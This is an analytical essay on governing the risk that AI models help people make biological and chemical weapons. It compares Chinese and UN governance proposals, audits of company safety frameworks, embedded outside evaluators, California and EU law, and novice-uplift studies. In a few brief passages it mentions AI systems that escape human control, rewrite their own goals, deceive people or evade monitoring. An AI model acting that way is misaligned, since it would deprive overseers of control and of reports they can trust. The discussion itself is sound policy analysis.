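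Xiao's premises are sound, but they describe two different gaps. Verification under the BWC would help establish whether a government was running a weapons programme. Xiao fears a terrorist with a modified model, and inspectors visiting declared laboratories would be unlikely to find him. Resolution 1540, which obliges every government to stop such people, comes closer to her problem but does not mention AI. A better BWC would be worth having for other reasons, but stopping the terrorist would require controls on what models can do, who can alter them, or who can buy the biological materials.

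Xiao also observes that rivalry between the great powers weakens trust and obstructs cooperation, and that developing countries struggle to access important biological databases. The access problem supports her demand for a wider forum, but the rivalry would make her proposal harder to carry out, because governments that distrust each other would have to negotiate the new rules. She also expects AI to improve early warning of outbreaks and decisions in an emergency.

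Even a successful negotiation might not change what any developer does. Shen Wei and Chen Xu'anli (2025), both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's law school, find in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* that international law fits AI poorly because its traditional sources are essentially agreements and customs among states. Controlling private actors depends on domestic law. If all 193 UN members ratified a treaty on AI and biology, Anthropic and DeepSeek would be as free as before until Washington and Beijing passed laws to carry it out.

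Shen and Chen still want international law on AI, and want China to propose some. But they think domestic law is faster because it can respond to particular uses as they arise, and they hope Chinese rules will spread abroad and shape international ones. This differs considerably from the idea that the UN should come first. It also resembles the way company policies shaped California law, except that Chinese legislation would be the model for others.

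### The countries outside the tests

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues from November 2025, contains the fullest Chinese-led case for universality. Its proposals go well beyond the broader testing and emergency halt that it is known for. The contributors included academics from China and abroad, as well as employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The report lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta without hostility as industry self-regulation, next to a set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance.

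Zeng and colleagues argue for going further because AI models and their effects cross borders, so a gap in one country's rules can endanger every other country. They call this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Only some countries are exploring common standards and joint tests for CBRN risks. More generally, 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, and only seven countries had taken part in all of them. Zeng and colleagues conclude that monitoring and testing should be open to the whole world and that the UN should be at the centre.

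The figures are better evidence about which countries have a say than about safety. Most of the 118 absent countries have no company that could train a leading model, so their absence leaves few dangerous models untested. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading developers, since very few are based elsewhere. The absent countries have a strong claim to be heard because an epidemic would affect them too, but that claim concerns legitimacy, and more signatures would not by themselves make any model safer.

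Wider participation could add a danger in this field. Zeng and colleagues want international bodies to organise regular joint assessments of advanced models and publish the results. A good test on pathogens would show which models help most with making a weapon, and with which steps, and some of the governments entitled to see the results might be running secret weapons programmes. The OPCW's confidential inspections suggest that the problem is manageable, but somebody would still have to decide which states could see what, and that would make participation less equal.

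The report proposes four measures for the gravest risks:

- States would agree on requirements for using AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile applications, and would trace what AI is finally used for.
- A worldwide mechanism would monitor advanced models through shared testing platforms, standard risk indicators and regular assessments.
- International rules would cover computing power, data and open-source algorithms, in order to limit misuse at the source.
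- If a catastrophic risk appeared, governments could jointly suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology flows, or halt a deployment.

Tracing final uses is a familiar idea from export control, where a supplier asks what a buyer intends to do with a machine or a chemical. It could work for a model that runs on a company's servers, but hardly for an open-weight model. The proposed rules on open-source algorithms are too general to show whether the experts would restrict the release of a dangerous model. Early warning looks more practical. Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standardised risk assessments and share the results, so a government would not have to wait for a company to publish.

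The experts concede to defenders of company frameworks that multilateral negotiations typically take years, while AI changes monthly or even weekly. According to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University made a similar complaint when sixteen Chinese science organisations released the initiative, saying that governance was not keeping pace and that a broader consensus was hard to build. Zeng and colleagues propose regular reviews of technical standards and mutual recognition of test results. This is a reasonable way to keep an existing system up to date, because specialists could update a threshold without reopening a treaty, but governments would still have to spend years setting the system up.

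They also warn that rules made by a single actor are less legitimate and less effective, and that large technology companies may come to control the officials who are supposed to regulate them. The first warning applies equally to a government that decides alone. Under their proposal, leading developers would remain responsible for assessing and managing the risks of their most advanced models, and the people affected would gain a right to supervise them. Company testing would presumably remain the first step, but much more of it would be open to outsiders.

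### Who could stop a dangerous model

Zeng and colleagues use the World Health Organization's emergency committees as a precedent for the emergency halt. These committees advise on whether an outbreak is an international emergency and on what countries should do. Neither they nor the WHO can force a government to comply. A similar UN body could recommend withdrawing a model, but a national authority would have to order it. A binding order from the Security Council would need both the United States and China to agree, and they are the two countries with the most to lose from halting their own companies' models.

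Zhou Hui has argued for giving China such a national authority. In a later essay, also summarised in AI Safety in China, he writes that AI's risks are systemic, so the country cannot develop first and regulate later. He argues that China's existing rules are fragmented and that it is often unclear who has the authority to act. He wants a comprehensive law, followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Zhou was thinking of superintelligent systems that escape human control, but the same power could be used against a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon.

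His proposal addresses the greatest weakness of a voluntary framework. A company can promise to stop, and may well keep the promise, but it cannot stop a competitor, and nobody can make it stop if it changes its mind. A government can force any company within its borders to stop. The State Council would have no authority over American laboratories, though, and foreigners would have no way to demand an explanation if the Council chose not to act.

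Suspending deployment does little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, so the government would need to act before an open-weight model is released. To do that, it would have to know what the model could do, and the developer would usually find out first. A legal power to halt models is therefore of limited use against weapons unless the law also requires testing and prompt reporting.

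Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the national legislature and a law professor at Tsinghua, acknowledges that Chinese jurists disagree on whether a comprehensive AI law is needed. He saw no immediate urgency for one, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). An essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), warns that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat AI as uniform and let anxiety about risk drive the law. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends moving fast in small steps. Another group of scholars had already drafted a law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, in which Zhang and Yang set out when developers, providers or users would be liable for misuse.

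The official position has since moved towards Zhou Hui's. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a law. It is unclear whether the law will include a power to suspend models.

### Safety as a way of staying ahead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading AI laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would take similar steps. Amodei also called for continued controls on advanced chip exports to China and for action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The reaction in China concerned this proposal and its motives, not weapons or the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy, although the same logic could apply to them.

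Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, saw the appeal as an attempt by the leading companies to turn a temporary lead into permanent institutional barriers. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and argued that a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University said the barriers would come from additional safety tests, outside audits and compliance requirements, which established companies could afford but smaller and later ones would struggle to pay for. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences called the affair a fight over who defines the industry's rules. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics argued that demands presented as safety measures served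 to preserve American technological dominance.

Amodei's own words give the commentators some evidence of a mixed motive. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added a commercial motive, saying that Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic on cost and performance. But a rule can serve its author's interests and still work, just as a strict braking standard saves lives even if it benefits a carmaker with excellent brakes.

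Liu Dian's argument is stronger because it concerns effects, which one can check without knowing what Amodei was thinking. But it does not fit a voluntary safety framework very well. A company that adopts such a framework pays for the tests, turns away some customers and perhaps delays a release, while its competitors bear none of these costs unless a government makes the requirements compulsory. California's law applies to large developers, which spares the small newcomers Liu worries about, though a similar law elsewhere could cover a large Chinese company.

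Of the rules meant to keep AI from helping people make weapons, a restriction on releasing model weights would probably do the most commercial harm. If governments required developers to keep secret the weights of any model above a biological threshold, Chinese developers would lose much more than companies that already keep theirs secret. According to Global Times, Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and more than 113,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen series alone. The newspaper presents these figures as proof of success. They also show how much Chinese developers could lose under a restriction, and how many copies could not be recalled if one of the original models turned out to be dangerous. The rule would favour Anthropic, but it could still be justified, depending on how much the models help people make weapons. None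 of these commentators discussed that question.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is, because doing so raises their political importance and their valuation. A developer might therefore exaggerate its model's ability to help with weapons, in which case its warnings need independent checking as much as its reassurances do. The incentive has limits, since a company that announces a dangerous model also invites regulation and has to pay for stronger safeguards.

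Global Times itself relied largely on company disclosures, of the kind that safety frameworks encourage, for evidence that the risks were real. On the same day as the article with Liu's remarks, it published Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), which cited Anthropic's account of misuse of its models, including biological misuse, and OpenAI's announcement that a model had reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity. Chen also quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. That objection is consistent with accepting the companies' evidence of danger.

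The position the commentators criticised has real support. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as saying that AI companies can regulate themselves. Amodei holds a different view, and proposed principles for legislation in a later essay. Some of the Chinese criticism therefore concerns American companies' influence over public rules rather than self-regulation. Li Yang covers both in the column, asking governments for compulsory safety rules and competition authorities for protection against rules that shelter the leading companies.

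### Limits that developers may not see coming

Senior Chinese AI figures returned to Amodei's proposal on 2 December 2026 at a forum in Hong Kong organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore (Xie, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, 2026). Much of the panel discussion concerned AI systems that build their own successors. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the discussion, drawing on the South China Morning Post.

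Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and argued that any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions would miss most of the weapons problem, because the danger comes from the person asking. A model that correctly explains a step in making a toxin is answering questions well, as its designers intended.

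Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation. Aviation is a good comparison for mandatory reporting but a poor one for relying on the market, because passengers avoid an airline whose aircraft crash, while the victims of a biological attack are unlikely to be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker. In September, Li Yang had argued nearly the opposite of Gong, saying that the industry's risks are badly priced and the public bears the liability.

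Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who advises China's cabinet, raised the most serious difficulty. He warned that developers of the most advanced models may be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. He was discussing self-improving systems, but capability thresholds for weapons depend on the same foresight. If a developer learns only after release that its model can guide an amateur through a dangerous procedure, a promise to have safeguards ready before that point offers little protection.

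UN officials would foresee the dangers no better, since they would rely on the same imperfect tests, probably later and with less access. Xue's warning is a good reason to set thresholds well below the level of real danger, to have several independent teams test a model, and to keep monitoring it after release. Governments can require all of this, but a company can also do it without waiting for them, and the uncertainty is a reason to start early.

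### Specialists who want safeguards now

Some Chinese experts who work on biological risk put less emphasis on who makes the rules. In February 2026, after unofficial talks between Chinese and American specialists, Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), signed a statement with Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) asks the international community to invest in technical guardrails against the misuse of AI tools for biology, and to assess the emerging risks jointly.

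The two organisations also want mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, the making of DNA or RNA to order. A company that sells synthetic DNA would have to check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Unlike a chatbot filter, this screening can stop someone who has used an open-weight model with no protections, because that person still needs the physical material. It also makes sense for companies to carry out the checks, since they see the orders, and for national law to make the checks compulsory, so that a careless supplier can't win business by skipping them.

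The statement Dai signed does not mention frontier safety frameworks, so signing it was not an endorsement of them. It does not mention the UN or the BWC either. Dai and Yassif agree with Chinese officials that no country can manage the problem alone, but countries could begin the measures Dai and Yassif ask for under domestic law while developing shared standards. Neither suggests that safeguards should wait for a treaty.

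AI scientists have made similar arguments, with more emphasis on governments. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's most prominent computer scientists, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London for the fifth in a series of dialogues on AI safety. According to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants signed a statement urging states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse techniques as a common threat and to work together to prevent it. Non-state groups with limited technical skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, they warned, which is less time than most treaties take to go from proposal to entry into force.

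## What audits and company conduct show

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least check how much the documents promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the promises of all twelve companies that had published a framework, using standards taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

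### How much the frameworks promise

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A score of 0 per cent means the framework never mentions the criterion, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The table below gives the results and the weapons that METR found mentioned in each framework in December 2025.

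| Developer | Home country | Weapons covered | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | All CBRN | 34 | 49 |
| OpenAI | United States | Biological, chemical | 33 | 35 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Biological | 24 | 38 |
| Meta | United States | Biological, chemical | 21 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | All CBRN | 20 | 12 |
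| Microsoft | United States | All CBRN | 18 | 25 |
| Amazon | United States | All CBRN | 18 | 21 |
| xAI | United States | All CBRN | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | United States | All CBRN | 16 | 23 |
| Magic | United States | Biological | 11 | 10 |
| Naver | South Korea | Biological, chemical | 10 | 18 |
| Cohere | Canada | None | 8 | 7 |

These scores are low, though the nuclear and aviation industries had decades to develop the practices the researchers used as a standard. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap is widest in governance, where the best commitments would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt these without any new science.

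The frameworks score fairly well on defining who decides, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent for a defined procedure for going ahead with a model or holding it back. They score much lower on checks of that decision by anyone else. Seven score zero on internal audit, and all twelve score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Outside audits are somewhat more common. G42 promises one every year. Anthropic promised one roughly every year in the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor under those terms could confirm that the right people had met and signed a report on a model's biological abilities, but would not check whether they had judged the model correctly.

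Some of the better reporting commitments are limited in a way that matters for legitimacy, because each company chooses who hears about a danger that would cross borders, and each starts with its own government. Anthropic undertook to notify an American government body when a model needed more than its basic protections, and to share worrying CBRN findings with AI safety institutes and an industry group. G42 promises its more detailed information to the government of the UAE.

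A score for a document is weak evidence of what a company does. Some developers may be more careful in private than on paper, and others may break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published account of its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well for having a threshold that is far too high. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

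The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar verdict by a different method. Seven experts graded nine leading developers on public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, the Chinese scholar who jointly led the World Internet Conference report. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers complained that companies seldom give their thresholds in numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also noted that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group.

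The same index gave the Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai a D- in this category and DeepSeek an F, mainly because none of them has published a framework. It describes leaving safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". That criticism is reasonable, since a company knows its own models best. But an index that rewards company documents will give a lower grade to any firm that relies on public rules, however good those rules are, and a Chinese official could fairly say that companies are supposed to obey regulators.

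### Twelve firms from four countries

Nine of the twelve developers are American, and none is Chinese. Coverage is very poor by country but much better by ability to build the most capable models, since the American nine include the companies at the top of the field. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, gives a more recent picture of the largest developers. Five of its nine companies had frameworks, all of them American-owned. The four without were the three Chinese developers and Mistral, from France.

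Chinese companies are not alone in failing to publish a framework. Besides the three Chinese firms that signed the Seoul commitments but never produced one, METR lists Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. Signing evidently did not bind any of the six. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments.

Even the companies that have frameworks share no common rule on weapons. Bengio and colleagues found in their international survey that frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. The extracts METR has collected show how the thresholds differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold is met when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Meta's critical threshold is met when a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only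 matched what a rival already offered might not count. Microsoft has four levels and places help for a trained expert with a known weapon on the second. The same model could therefore require strict safeguards at one company but not at another.

The missing companies also affect the rules of the others. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to judge their own safeguards relative to what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without protection, its own model would add little risk, so it might lower the safeguards it required of itself. A single careless developer anywhere in the world can therefore lead careful ones to loosen their standards, even though the reasoning is sensible when applied to one company's contribution to the risk. Zeng and colleagues made much the same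 point about countries with their image of a barrel and its shortest stave.

This strengthens the universality objection more than the number of firms alone does, but the gap that matters is among the few companies able to train such models rather than among the many states that have none.

### Changing the rules

Anthropic has revised its policy often, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and two of the revisions bear directly on weapons. In the first, in May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring that its security against theft of model weights withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled people who already had access to the company's systems. Shortly afterward it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which included that security. The change may have been realistic, since few companies could stop such a person. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement days before it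 had to meet it, and will find it hard to show outsiders that the timing was innocent.

In February 2026, version 3 of the policy went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause training more capable models if it could not protect them adequately, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic would now only consider a pause, depending partly on competitors. It explained this change but did not explain why the same revision removed radiological and nuclear risks.

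Anthropic's board of directors approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is more outside involvement than most developers allow. Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a clear oversight body beyond its board, and Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". But Anthropic chooses whom to consult, and no government or foreign scientist had a vote on the nuclear and radiological deletion, though they could compare the new text with the old and object.

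Other developers have also weakened their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards with a statement that it might show them unredacted documents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier promises to pause, and that OpenAI and Meta had weakened theirs. One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular for undermining frameworks "across the board".

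A rule that never changed would be worse in some respects. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure a model's help with a pathogen, and a fixed rule would leave a company unable to correct a bad threshold. Defenders of company frameworks are right that quick revision is an advantage over treaties. But companies rarely publish enough for a reader to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues suggest a log of changes, with reasons, which would take little effort and partly address the problem.

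### Deciding who gets access

Safety frameworks deal mainly with what a model can do. Developers decide separately who may use it, and those decisions affect China much more than the frameworks do. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that Chinese owners control.

The exclusion became more consequential in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations early access to its Mythos model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Keeping such a model from the general public was plainly defensible. But the flaws were in software used worldwide, and Anthropic alone decided which defenders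 would get a head start, although a hospital in Chengdu needed to repair them as much as one in Chicago.

Access matters differently for cyberattack tools and biological weapons. Defenders need a strong cyber model to find vulnerabilities, while very few people need a model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Nationality is also a crude way to identify dangerous customers for biology models, since a terrorist may live in Ohio and a scientist in Wuhan may be working on a vaccine. If a country has a weapons programme, blocking the country has the real benefit of making the model harder for that programme to use, but it also denies help to all the legitimate researchers there.

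The American government then overruled a developer's judgement that its model was safe enough to release. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Within days the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend the model, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government acted much faster than any treaty body could have. This met the demand that governments decide such things, but a single government made the decision for everyone.

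Foreign governments have a further reason to doubt that these companies can judge security neutrally. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and sought defence work. Anthropic has kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract over them. Even so, a Chinese or Iranian official has no particular reason to trust a US military supplier to decide which weapons knowledge the world may have. American officials likewise allege that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

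### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies' best answer to the accountability objection came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic may require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

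Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. This argument applies especially well to weapons, since a full account of how a model performed on questions about a pathogen would help malicious people. The company is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, though evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish.

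METR's first results show what this kind of access can achieve, although they concern AI systems that speed up AI research rather than weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Until then, usually only the company itself had enough information to judge whether its models had crossed such a threshold. METR's evaluators had seen private evidence and disagreed with Anthropic's judgment publicly, which Anthropic had no power to prevent.

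In a companion report published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but a smaller one than the phrase "independent assessment" suggests.

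OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce as assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI must approve each participant. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can request redactions, but a safety committee of its parent foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and says that it does not have employee-level access.

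Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and considers it essential that it can publicly explain the limits on its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also concluded that the programme falls well short of that promise.

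A more basic limitation for weapons is that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of judging whether OpenAI set its biological threshold in the right place, or whether a given model has crossed it. They are looking at whether models deceive people, evade monitoring or work against their developers. A health ministry that wanted an independent opinion on either question about the threshold would not get one from this programme.

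The negotiations behind these agreements also show how much the evaluators depend on the companies. In September Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", but by October both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival, and discussed having employees watch them work. Reuters also noted that the companies choose who reviews them and no agreed standards or legislation govern the reviews.

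The OPCW's inspections share some of these limits. Chemical inspectors also keep trade secrets, and a member state can refuse particular individuals on the inspectorate's list. The difference is that a chemical company cannot end the inspections because it disliked the last report, or choose a friendlier inspectorate, whereas OpenAI can decide next year not to renew Transluce's access. Transluce could do little in response except make the decision known.

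### Promises with legal force

Two sets of public rules now apply to some of these decisions. One is California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law's definition of such a risk includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

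This is close to the log of changes that the SaferAI researchers wanted, and a company that ignores its published promises now risks a penalty. But the state does not say where the biological threshold should be, so a developer that sets it too high and keeps to it has obeyed the law. The fine is also small for companies that Reuters describes as seeking valuations of a trillion dollars. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework, particularly when so much of the text uses the word "may".

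Another weakness is that the promises the attorney general can enforce may be narrower than those most readers think of as Anthropic's safety policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic could weaken that policy without changing the Frontier Compliance Framework.

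The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which places duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four risks, including CBRN weapons. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, they must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, where public officials can read and question them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

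Neither system has a long record. The European Commission only gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. For now, both laws probably affect mainly what companies write and how carefully they read it before publishing. This effect has some value but is hard to measure from outside the companies.

European law is also partly universal, because it applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the EU market. In principle, that includes a Chinese developer with no framework. The law would be difficult to enforce against a firm that has no European office and whose model anyone can download, and the Act doesn't cover models that are kept off the EU market.

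The audits and the companies' conduct support the objection about accountability more than the other two. Law can also do the most about this objection, because a single government can inspect, question and fine any company in its jurisdiction without an agreement with anyone abroad. Both laws could go further, for example by requiring an outside judgement on each biological threshold and by letting a regulator choose the evaluator.

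Better enforcement does not resolve the objection about legitimacy, because it does not change who makes the rules. Californians elected the legislature that passed Senate Bill 53, and Europeans have a say in the AI Act. People in Kenya and China had no part in either law, but that would not protect them from an epidemic. Even if California set an excellent threshold, Chinese critics could accept the number and still ask why California should be the one to choose it. National law may even strengthen the complaint, because it is made in a state's name, unlike a company's private policy.

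For example, Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report on AI research at the company. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that publishing the redacted material could speed up other developers. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the committee needs the evidence to judge the risks to its constituents. Those constituents are as exposed to Anthropic's mistakes as Californians are, but their elected representatives were asking the company to share the evidence voluntarily.

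## What tests of AI models show about weapons risk

Byrne's committee has to ask Anthropic for evidence because nobody can tell what an AI model can do without testing it. Even models from the same company differ a great deal. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5, which it judged to be close to replacing the few experts who could design a new kind of biological weapon. Three weeks later it released Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 could give limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons.

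A model-level risk is a danger that depends on what a particular model can do and how its developer releases it. A single rule for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 would have either kept scientists from using Sonnet 5, with little gain in safety, or left Mythos 5 underprotected. This is a good reason to decide about models one at a time, as company frameworks do, provided that tests can distinguish such models.

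### Written questions and laboratory work

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers can use to compare a model with human specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology, and the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Specialists working without AI average about 22 per cent. The leading model of 2025 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

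Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners can get correct answers out of AI models, which a model's own high score doesn't show. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet, and the other 47 did one or the other. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores existed, but the experts had at most half an hour per question, which probably makes the novices look better by comparison. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people may get more out of the models with practice.

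Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could consult the leading models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other half had only the internet.

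Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues then pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

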